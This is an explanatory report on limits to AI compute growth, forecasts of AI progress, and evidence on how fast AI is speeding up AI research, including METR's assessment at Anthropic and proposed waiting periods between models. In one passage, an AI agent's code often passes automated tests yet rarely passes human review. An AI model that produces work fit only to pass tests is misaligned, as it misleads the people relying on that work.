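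Since 2024, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months (3.3-fold growth a year), while the record for electrical power has doubled every ten months (2.3-fold a year). Computing has grown faster because each watt yields about 1.4 times as much computing each year. AI worldwide now draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as the state of New York.

Cloud companies and AI developers don't control the power supply for the data centres they decide to build. The grid operator has to check whether its lines can carry the load. The utility may have to add lines, substations and transformers, and someone may have to build a power plant. The largest American power plants have taken two to six years to build. Federal environmental reviews averaged about four and a half years between 2010 and 2018, though Epoch AI expects them to be less of an obstacle in the current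 political climate. Local authorities also have a say, so residents who object to noise, exhaust, water use or higher electricity bills can delay or stop a project.

Developers can afford to pay a lot to avoid these delays, because electricity is a small part of their costs. In the earlier example of a $50 billion data centre, doubling the price of electricity would raise the yearly revenue the owner needs by about 4%, while an idle first year would raise it by about 25%.

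Burning gas on site is often the quickest way to power a data centre without waiting for a grid connection. xAI used gas turbines to start its Colossus data centre in Memphis quickly, and people there objected to the exhaust. Developers who choose on-site gas have to wait for turbines instead, which only a few manufacturers make in large sizes, and they still need a gas supply and air permits.

Data centres can make better use of the existing grid by drawing less power at peak times or switching to batteries. Utilities build grids for the few hours of highest demand, so there is spare capacity for most of the year. A data centre that shut down completely for 50 hours a year would lose only 0.6% of its computing time. Training is easier to pause than serving customers, who expect immediate answers. Batteries could keep the centre running instead, but a one-gigawatt centre would need four gigawatt-hours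 of storage to cover a four-hour peak, and batteries do not help with a shortage that lasts for days.

Some companies propose to put data centres in orbit, where sunlight is almost constant and they would not have to wait for a grid connection. If solar panels there yield 300 watts per square metre, a one-gigawatt centre would need more than three square kilometres of them, plus large radiators to shed heat. The idea was still experimental in November 2025, when the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with a single H100. The chips on the ground were by then equivalent to millions of H100s. Orbital data centres would also need the same scarce memory and processors as those on the ground.

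### Longer waits for larger projects

The more computing power a developer wants to add, the further down the supply chain someone has to build. Epoch AI estimated the waits in 2025:

| Size of the investment | What has to happen first | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About half a year |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
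| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre and a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Put new machines into an existing chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase adds roughly a year to the wait. With longer waits, investors also learn later whether the last round of spending paid off, and may hold back the next round until they know. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing power in 2025, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI calculated that longer waits would delay this to about 2035.

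The leading developers have not slowed down so far. In November 2026, Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Both companies have signed contracts years ahead rather than waiting to see what each investment earns. They may still slow down later, when their orders are large enough to require new chip factories.

Memory looks like the tightest constraint for 2027 and at least the first half of 2028. After that, advanced processors are most likely to be the limit. TSMC's managers said in spring 2026 that new factories take two to three years and that shortages would not ease before 2027 or 2028, according to VectorShift (2026). By then AI may be using so much of the world's advanced chip production that outbidding phone makers for capacity no longer helps much. Power is harder to rank, because shortages vary by location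 and developers can avoid some of them by spending more.

Zavier Wong, a market analyst, argues in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) that chip makers would quickly be affected if their biggest buyers slowed spending, whether because of funding costs or because AI developers held back new models. Slower spending would ease the shortages, but it would also confirm suppliers' fear of building too much.

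### What slower compute growth would do to AI progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) forecasts how slower growth in compute would affect AI progress. It measures progress by an AI system's time horizon, which is how long a human would take to do the software tasks that the system completes in 50% of attempts. The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, while the compute that OpenAI used for research and training also grew exponentially.

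Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on the effective compute used in training. Algorithms improve according to the research equation, but with compute for experiments in place of research effort. In the long run, algorithmic efficiency then grows r times as fast as compute for experiments, where r is the returns to research. If compute for training and for experiments grow at the same rate, the result is

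growth of time horizon = e × (1 + r) × growth of compute

Here e is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute when the algorithms stay the same. Compute counts twice because it is used both to train larger models and to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate e at about 0.45 and take r for OpenAI, about 0.95, from earlier work. With these numbers, the time horizon doubles about every seven months if compute grows fourfold a year, which fits the record well. If compute only doubles each year, half the growth rate on a logarithmic scale, the time horizon takes nearly 14 months to double.

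The model works only if e stays constant as compute grows. To test this, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because models in the same family use the same algorithms and differ only in compute. A single value of e explained 91% of the variation in time horizons within the groups they compared, and 95% after they corrected for how efficiently each model had used its training compute. This supports a constant e reasonably well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but the evidence comes from only two families, and the gains seemed to level off slightly for the largest models.

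The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028, and then extends the final year's growth rate. With this slowdown, AI that can do month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. The delays grow if the levelling-off in the largest models is real. For example, a one-week time horizon then comes seven years late rather than two.

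If old chips keep running, the world's computing power would continue to grow, though more slowly, even after factories stopped increasing their output. Suppose the amount added each year has grown 2.5-fold annually and then stays constant. The total would still grow 60% in the first year, 38% in the second and 27% in the third. The time horizon would double about every 20 months if developers' compute grew at the first year's rate, and about every 30 months at the second year's.

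The forecast's main weakness is that it leaves out researchers, whether human or AI. Adding human researchers changes the result only slightly, with a halving of compute growth cutting the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. AI researchers could make a large difference, because better AI would speed up research even without more chips, and Whitfill and colleagues say their assumptions rule this out. Time horizons have grown faster since 2025 than the trend the forecast started from, so its calendar dates are already out of date. The delays it predicts will hold only if experiments need so much compute that extra AI researchers cannot make up for a shortage of chips.

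## How AI research by AI feeds back on itself

Whether AI could make up for a shortage of chips depends on which parts of research it can do. One turn of the software loop involves several kinds of work, and AI speeds up some much more than others.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a researcher suspects a change in the training method would let a model learn more from the same data. The researcher writes code for the change, trains a few small models with and without it, and decides whether the difference is real and likely to hold for a much larger model. If so, the change goes into the next big training run along with many others. The finished model then helps with the next round of ideas, code and experiments.

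AI helps most with writing code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Debugging is harder to hand over to AI. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

The evidence on ideas and judgement is mixed. In some situations, models predict better than experts which research ideas will work. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test of research decisions in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. They also cite a study of AI doing research on its own that found weaknesses both in carrying out the work and in "taste", the sense of which questions are worth pursuing.

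Experiments and training depend mainly on chips. AI can start experiments and watch them day and night, but it can't make the same chips finish a week's calculation in a day. Experiments took about 90% of the compute that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs took 10%. A final run can last three months or more, and AI shortens it only by making the training more efficient.

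The steps that AI doesn't speed up limit how much it can speed up research overall. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, half of them spent on coding and half on waiting for experiments. If AI does the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 5.5 weeks, which is only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed. If AI instead speeds up nine of the ten weeks tenfold, the project takes 1.9 weeks and is over five times as fast. Automating the last steps therefore adds more speed than automating the first. Real researchers gain somewhat more than these figures suggest, because faster coding lets them try ideas they would otherwise have skipped.

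### The case for a self-sustaining loop

Once AI can do every step, the research workforce could become enormous. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens, or word fragments, a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced about half a million tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Chan and colleagues divide the first figure by the second to get the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that leading developers employ. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models, and using all of that capacity for research would leave none for customers.

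A workforce of this size would make progress much faster, but progress would keep speeding up only if r, the returns to research, is above one. Epoch AI estimated r for several kinds of software by comparing past gains in efficiency with growth in research effort. Forethought lists the results: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best use of limited resources), 1.4 for training image-recognition models and 3.5 for problem solvers. Only the image-recognition figure comes from the kind of AI discussed here.

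Davidson and Houlden raised these figures because efficiency measures only count doing the same task with less compute, while research also produces models that can do new tasks. They also made a downward adjustment because AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would each have less compute for experiments. Their central estimate is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Eth and Davidson (2025) conclude in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that the loop could overcome diminishing returns, and Forethought gives their range for r as 0.5 to 2. Forethought puts the chance that the software loop alone would accelerate at about 50%, leaving aside regulation and other human limits.

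A later study by Ho and Whitfill, which Chan and colleagues rely on, found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. The uncertainty is still large. Only one of the three 90% ranges lies entirely above one, and the widest runs from 0.4 to 2.7. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the authors who published in each area, which misses people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped.

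Chan and colleagues used these estimates to calculate how quickly a fully automated loop would speed up. Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency, the pace of progress increases tenfold in about 17 months.

λ is above one, which is odd because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 1 and r is unchanged, the tenfold increase takes about 23 months instead of 17, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on λ. It depends far more on r staying above one and on having enough compute for experiments.

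Davidson and Houlden made a similar forecast in 2025, in which r falls as software approaches its limits. They estimated a probability of about 60% that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten years of progress into that time. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, three years of progress is a thousandfold gain, and nearly all of it would have to come from software.

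Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself while people still do part of the research. They measure AI's capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. With r at about 1, they calculate that each point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the loop to sustain itself. Anthropic's best models gained about 16 points between February 2025 and spring 2026, so productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, which, even if right, is only 9% a point. But the effect of each point has probably been rising, so an average over the period may understate the loop's present strength.

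### Experiments that need compute

In a fully automated loop, millions of automated researchers would share the chips that a few thousand people use for experiments today. How much they could achieve depends on whether research labour and compute are substitutes or complements. Substitutes can largely replace one another, as when more thought about one experiment might make ten others unnecessary. Complements, like drivers and lorries, are useful only together.

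Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. Suppose labour and compute contribute equally to research today, and AI then multiplies labour by 100 while compute stays fixed. If the elasticity is 2, research effort rises about 30-fold. If it is 0.5, research effort stays below double its original level, however much labour is added.

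In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute from changes in the price of compute relative to researchers' pay. Labour and compute came out as substitutes when their model of research used all the compute available for experiments, and as complements when it used the number of experiments near the size of the largest current models that this compute could run.

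The same history can support opposite conclusions. In a made-up example, compute becomes three times cheaper relative to wages over some years, developers use ten times as much of it per researcher, and the largest training run grows 30-fold.

| What counts as the input | Change in its price relative to wages | Change in its use per researcher | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute for experiments | 3 times cheaper | 10 times as much | About 2 (substitutes) |
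| Experiments near the largest scale | 10 times dearer | One third as many | About 0.5 (complements) |

In the first row, developers bought far more compute when its price fell, as they would if compute could replace labour. In the second, they cut back only a little on large experiments when these became much more expensive, as they would if such experiments were essential.

The choice between the two depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Some methods that work in small models fail in large ones, which favours the second row. But researchers have long predicted the performance of large models from much smaller ones, and AI might find better ways to do this. Chan and colleagues point out that more efficient algorithms do not solve the problem by themselves. Such algorithms let experiments use less compute, but they also make the largest models more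 advanced, so the experiments have to become more ambitious too.

This is the most serious objection to the software loop, because if the second row is right, a fixed stock of chips would stop the loop almost immediately. The existing data cannot show whether it is right. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. A much cheaper alternative is to ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

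### Gains that depend on larger models

Another weakness of the estimates of r is that they come from years when compute was growing quickly. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whose results Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that algorithms for pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. Some of the apparent progress in software therefore helps only large training runs.

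The effect on r is considerable. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort has tripled every year. Dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of effort, both on a logarithmic scale, gives a different r for each published estimate of progress:

| Estimate of progress in algorithms | Growth per year | Resulting r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining at small scale | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pretraining at the largest scale | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
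| Pretraining, earlier estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of training, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages of training, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

Research effort may also now be growing faster than this. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would lower every figure in the last column unless progress sped up too.

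Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capabilities equal training compute multiplied by either the quality of the algorithms or training compute, whichever is smaller. If both are 10, capabilities are 100. If AI researchers then raise the quality of the algorithms to 1,000 without adding compute, capabilities stay at 100, because the better algorithms need more compute than anyone has. Doubling compute to 20 would then raise capabilities to 400.

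In reply, they suggest that researchers found algorithms suited to large scale because compute kept growing. Only universities, which have few chips, had much reason to look for methods that make the most of a fixed number. AI systems doing research with no prospect of more chips would look for them. That is plausible, but nobody knows how many such methods exist. Until someone tries to find them, the best guess is that an r measured while compute was growing is too high for a loop that gets no new chips.

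### A training run in every turn

However quickly AI systems do research, their discoveries do not make them better researchers until those discoveries are built into a model. If that always takes a new three-month training run, the loop can repeat at most four times a year.

Developers can avoid part of this delay by improving an existing model between training runs. They can also use gains in efficiency to shorten the runs. If training becomes eight times as efficient, a developer could halve the length of the run and still train the next model with four times as much effective compute. A run of the original length would provide eight times as much, so shorter runs mean smaller improvements from one model to the next.

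Four turns of the loop a year could still be enough for very rapid progress. If the gains in those turns were twofold, fourfold, eightfold and sixteenfold, software efficiency would rise about a thousandfold in a year, equal to the three years of progress in Davidson and Houlden's forecast. If each turn takes a fixed time, growth can't become infinite by a set date, but Ord shows that it can still be faster than exponential. The need for training runs is therefore a good argument against the most extreme forecasts but a weak one against a large acceleration. Eth and Davidson also see possible ways around this obstacle.

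### Growth spurts

AI will probably get better at some parts of AI research long before others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows because the parts AI has not improved limit the overall pace.

Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take half the compute. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total compute falls to 55% of the original. Another tenfold gain in the same process reduces it only to 50.5%. Someone who saw only the first gain might mistake it for the start of a runaway loop. Some processes also have little room for improvement. A program that already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

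AI is likely to make the quickest gains where results take little compute to check, such as making a trained model run faster. New model designs are harder because testing them may take a large training run. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but made hardly any progress after spending a few thousand dollars on a run. Improvements made by people cost more at first, roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, but the returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so it is better evidence of the overall pattern than of exactly where the gains stop.

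A spurt can turn into lasting acceleration if AI learns to do the remaining work before the gains run out. Chan and colleagues cite a model of software and hardware research in which fast enough automation overcomes such bottlenecks. They also say there are no data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate.

### Better at research than at other work

AI could also become much better at AI research without improving as quickly at other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed the software loop, so they could accelerate while doctors, lawyers and plumbers notice little change in what AI can do.

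One reason to expect this is data. The supply of internet text is likely to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can instead learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. Much of AI research can be checked this way too, since an agent can change a training program and see whether it runs faster. In biology, checking an answer may require a laboratory experiment, which is slower and more expensive.

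Narrow and broad abilities overlap. Programming and mathematics are valuable outside AI research, and a narrow system might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything. But if AI remains better at AI research than at most other work, the software loop would boost the investment loop less than its speed suggests, because customers pay for what AI can do for them. AI research could also accelerate sharply with little sign of it in economic statistics.

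### A deliberate delay

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to slow this loop. On 30 November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for legislation on the most advanced AI, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a powerful new model to help build a stronger one. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei's description of the waiting period as a "control rod", like those that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

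With a 60-day wait, a turn of the loop, in which one model helps build the next, would take about five months instead of three. The rule would matter more if training became faster, because the loop could not complete more than about six turns a year, however short the training runs became.

Anthropic itself has promised to wait only 14 days for now. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen this wait over time and has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security. Amodei thinks even a short wait stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

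The effect may be small. Gould and Bostock tested the proposal in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios for advanced AI. In the forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Researchers lose little during the wait because they can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The delay would be longer if each new AI model were a much bigger improvement, which is also when people would most need time to examine it.

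Some critics therefore want much more than the 14-day wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls it badly inadequate and supposes that dangerous capabilities might be only six generations of Claude away. Six such waits would delay them by only 12 weeks, even if research stopped completely during each one. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such AI first.

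David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, objects to government control over the pace of development. In September 2026, he said that fears about AI were "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. In August, before Amodei proposed the waiting period, Sacks had attacked an earlier plan for government testing as a "DMV for AI", after the American vehicle offices known for their queues. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes his prediction that such a system would slow American companies until China won and would end in "regulatory capture", in which established companies shape the rules to keep out competitors.

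Regulatory capture is a stronger objection to compulsory testing than to a waiting period for the most powerful new models. A small company may struggle to pay for tests and audits, whereas a waiting period would mostly hold back the companies already in the lead. The point about China applies to both policies, because a developer outside the law's reach could keep using its newest model straight away and would gain on the American companies each time it used one model to help build the next.

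## How much AI is speeding up AI research so far

The case for slowing the software loop depends partly on how fast it already runs. Published estimates of AI's effect range from a twelvefold gain to a small loss, partly because they measure different things. A gain in coding speed, for example, produces a much smaller gain in research.

### Estimates by staff

The highest figures come from Anthropic's employees. In October 2026, those using the company's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, on average. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double what employees had estimated for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

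METR considers these answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Employees gave them with little effort in informal Slack polls, and individual speedups don't measure how much faster the company is moving. If the whole company had sped up twelvefold, it would now make what used to be a year's progress in a month, but its models' benchmark scores have risen far more slowly than that.

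The question is also hard to answer because an employee has to imagine doing the same work without AI, and nobody would have attempted much of it otherwise. For example, someone might use AI to build a web page for monitoring experiments in ten minutes instead of a day, which is a very large speed-up on a task of little value.

METR (2026) therefore asked technical workers separately about speed and value. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR has some doubts about the size of even these figures. The upward trend is more credible than the level, because it would still appear if people exaggerated by about the same amount each year.

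### Eight times as much code

Code output is one thing a company can count. Anthropic's contributors merged 2.5 times as much code per day in the last quarter of 2025 as they did from 2021 to 2024. That rose to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out in July 2026 what this implies for a researcher's total output. The simplest version uses a standard economic formula:

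research output = code^s × other work^(1−s)

Here s is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa takes to be half. If the amount of code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83, because each of the three doublings of code raises output by about 41%.

The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, that researchers divide their time sensibly, and that AI helps only with coding. The last assumption makes the estimate too low. If AI also makes the other work 1.3 times as productive, the result is 3.22.

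One might expect the answer to depend on how easily extra code can replace other work, but it hardly does:

| Elasticity of substitution between code and other work | Increase in code written per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Increase in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75-fold |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83-fold |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91-fold |

In the first row, code is a poor replacement for other work, so researchers shift most of their time from coding to other work. To produce eight times as much code in the time left, they would have to write it 23 times as fast. In the last row, they spend nearly all their time coding but gain less per hour. The rows agree partly by luck, because their estimates are close only when code output rises about eightfold. With a twentyfold rise, they would be much further apart.

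The quality of the code is a bigger problem. In an early METR experiment, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If AI-written code is 1.83 times as long as human code that does the same thing, Anthropic's real increase is only 4.4-fold. Kwa also adjusts for AI helping less with the most important code, which lowers the estimated gain in research output to between 1.8 and 2.1 times. Researchers may also be writing code that hardly matters, because writing it has become easy and fun. Kwa's best guess is a gain of about 2.5 times from coding agents alone, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

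Even a correct figure for how much more researchers produce would overstate how much faster the company advances, because research also depends on compute. In a rough formula that Kwa borrows from Ryan Greenblatt, who studies the risks of advanced AI, the speed of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute unchanged, researchers who produce 2.83 times as much make research 1.77 times as fast, and they would have to produce 3.5 times as much to double its speed. The twelvefold gain in the staff polls, if it were real, would make research about 3.9 times as fast. Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling its pace is therefore compatible with researchers each getting more than twice as much done.

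### A randomised trial

Polls and code counts don't show how long the same work would take without AI. METR measured this in early 2025 with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they already planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for.

METR (2025) found that developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, although they thought it had made them about 20% faster. METR also gave a few of the tasks to an AI agent working alone. Its code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed human review.

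The trial is still good evidence against trusting self-reports, but it covers tools from February to June 2025 and says little about those of late 2026. A second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gave the results in a February update:

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
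| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both intervals from the second trial include the possibility of a slowdown. METR still thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, and that these estimates are too low because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI, and METR was paying $50 an hour, down from $150. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% did not submit some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.

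In a made-up example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts five of them to two hours each and makes no difference to the others, so it saves 40% of the developer's time. If the developer holds back from the study three of the five tasks that AI shortens, METR would measure a saving of only 23%.

Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to record the time spent on each task. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. These problems get worse as AI improves, since fewer people will agree to work without it. METR is considering shorter experiments, possibly with higher pay, and trials in which it sets the tasks itself.

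### Acceleration in public data

Researchers can also check whether AI capabilities are improving faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several possible trends in four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and a mathematics index. The best explanation was the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

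Faster progress therefore doesn't prove that AI is doing the research. Reasoning models arrived alongside more training by trial and error and more compute for each answer, and people could have made all these changes without AI's help. The acceleration may also be limited to programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had little data from before reasoning models.

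The rate of discovery is another possible measure. *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, an August 2026 study by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush in METR's *Notes*, examines public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models have raised that rate. These records track useful results rather than test scores. But the rate can also rise because more people are searching or more money is being spent, and AI companies often keep secret the algorithms most relevant to the software loop.

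### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence so far comes from METR's study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI developer. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined data on training compute, staffing, spending on AI agents and the scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

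METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main measurement behind this judgement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic reported a figure of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

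Other ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR sees two possible explanations for the gap between that figure and the doubling for Anthropic's models. Anthropic's earlier progress may look slower than it was, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. If the first explanation is right, much of the doubling comes from underestimating Anthropic's earlier progress.

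METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, since compute was growing no faster than before. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Kwa's calculation from code output gives almost exactly the same figure, but both figures are so uncertain that the match is probably luck.

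AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. Employees told METR that research done by AI on its own still contributed much less, although METR saw signs that this would soon change. METR found no clear evidence that algorithms, data or compute for training and experiments would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. It is not confident in this finding, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

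The index may exaggerate the acceleration because it concentrates on tasks with checkable answers. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the results may not carry over to more complex real-world work. The comparison period also begins before the first reasoning models, so some of the faster growth since then may come from them. But some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and an average since October 2025 partly hides that rise.

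Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose which depended on missing evidence, but it admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions, arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. That is a reasonable defence of keeping the evidence from competitors, but it does not explain why a second group of outside researchers could not check it in confidence.

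This result went against the expectations of METR's researchers, who wrote that a marked acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growth in compute. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). A finding that its investigators did not expect deserves somewhat more trust, especially when nobody else can see the data.

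### Anthropic's policy threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress, which Kwa describes as a doubling of the pace. In August 2026, the company said in a public document that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version expressed less certainty and gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

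In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic intends as an early warning. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the assessment as her colleagues' work, read it alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

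On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. The policy allows this because it counts expected speed-ups as well as observed ones.

The statement is therefore weak evidence about how much AI speeds up research today, though it shows that Anthropic expects the effect to grow. With METR's central figures, AI alone would account for a 1.8-fold speed-up, just short of a doubling. A slightly higher overall estimate, or a slightly larger share attributed to AI, would put current models above a doubling.

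### Twice as fast, but perhaps not self-sustaining

In the September 2026 calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by about 9%, less than the 15% that a self-sustaining loop needs. This may seem to contradict a doubling of the pace.

The 15% comes from two estimates. The first is that, across past models, each additional point on the index has taken roughly 15% more effective compute. The second is that returns to research are about 1, which means that making algorithms 15% more efficient takes 15% more research effort. If a one-point gain adds less than 15% to research effort, it does not add enough to produce the next point.

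The 9% may be too high. It is based on the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate. Even if the fourfold gain for researchers is real, research would be only 2.1 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula, which is about 5% per point.

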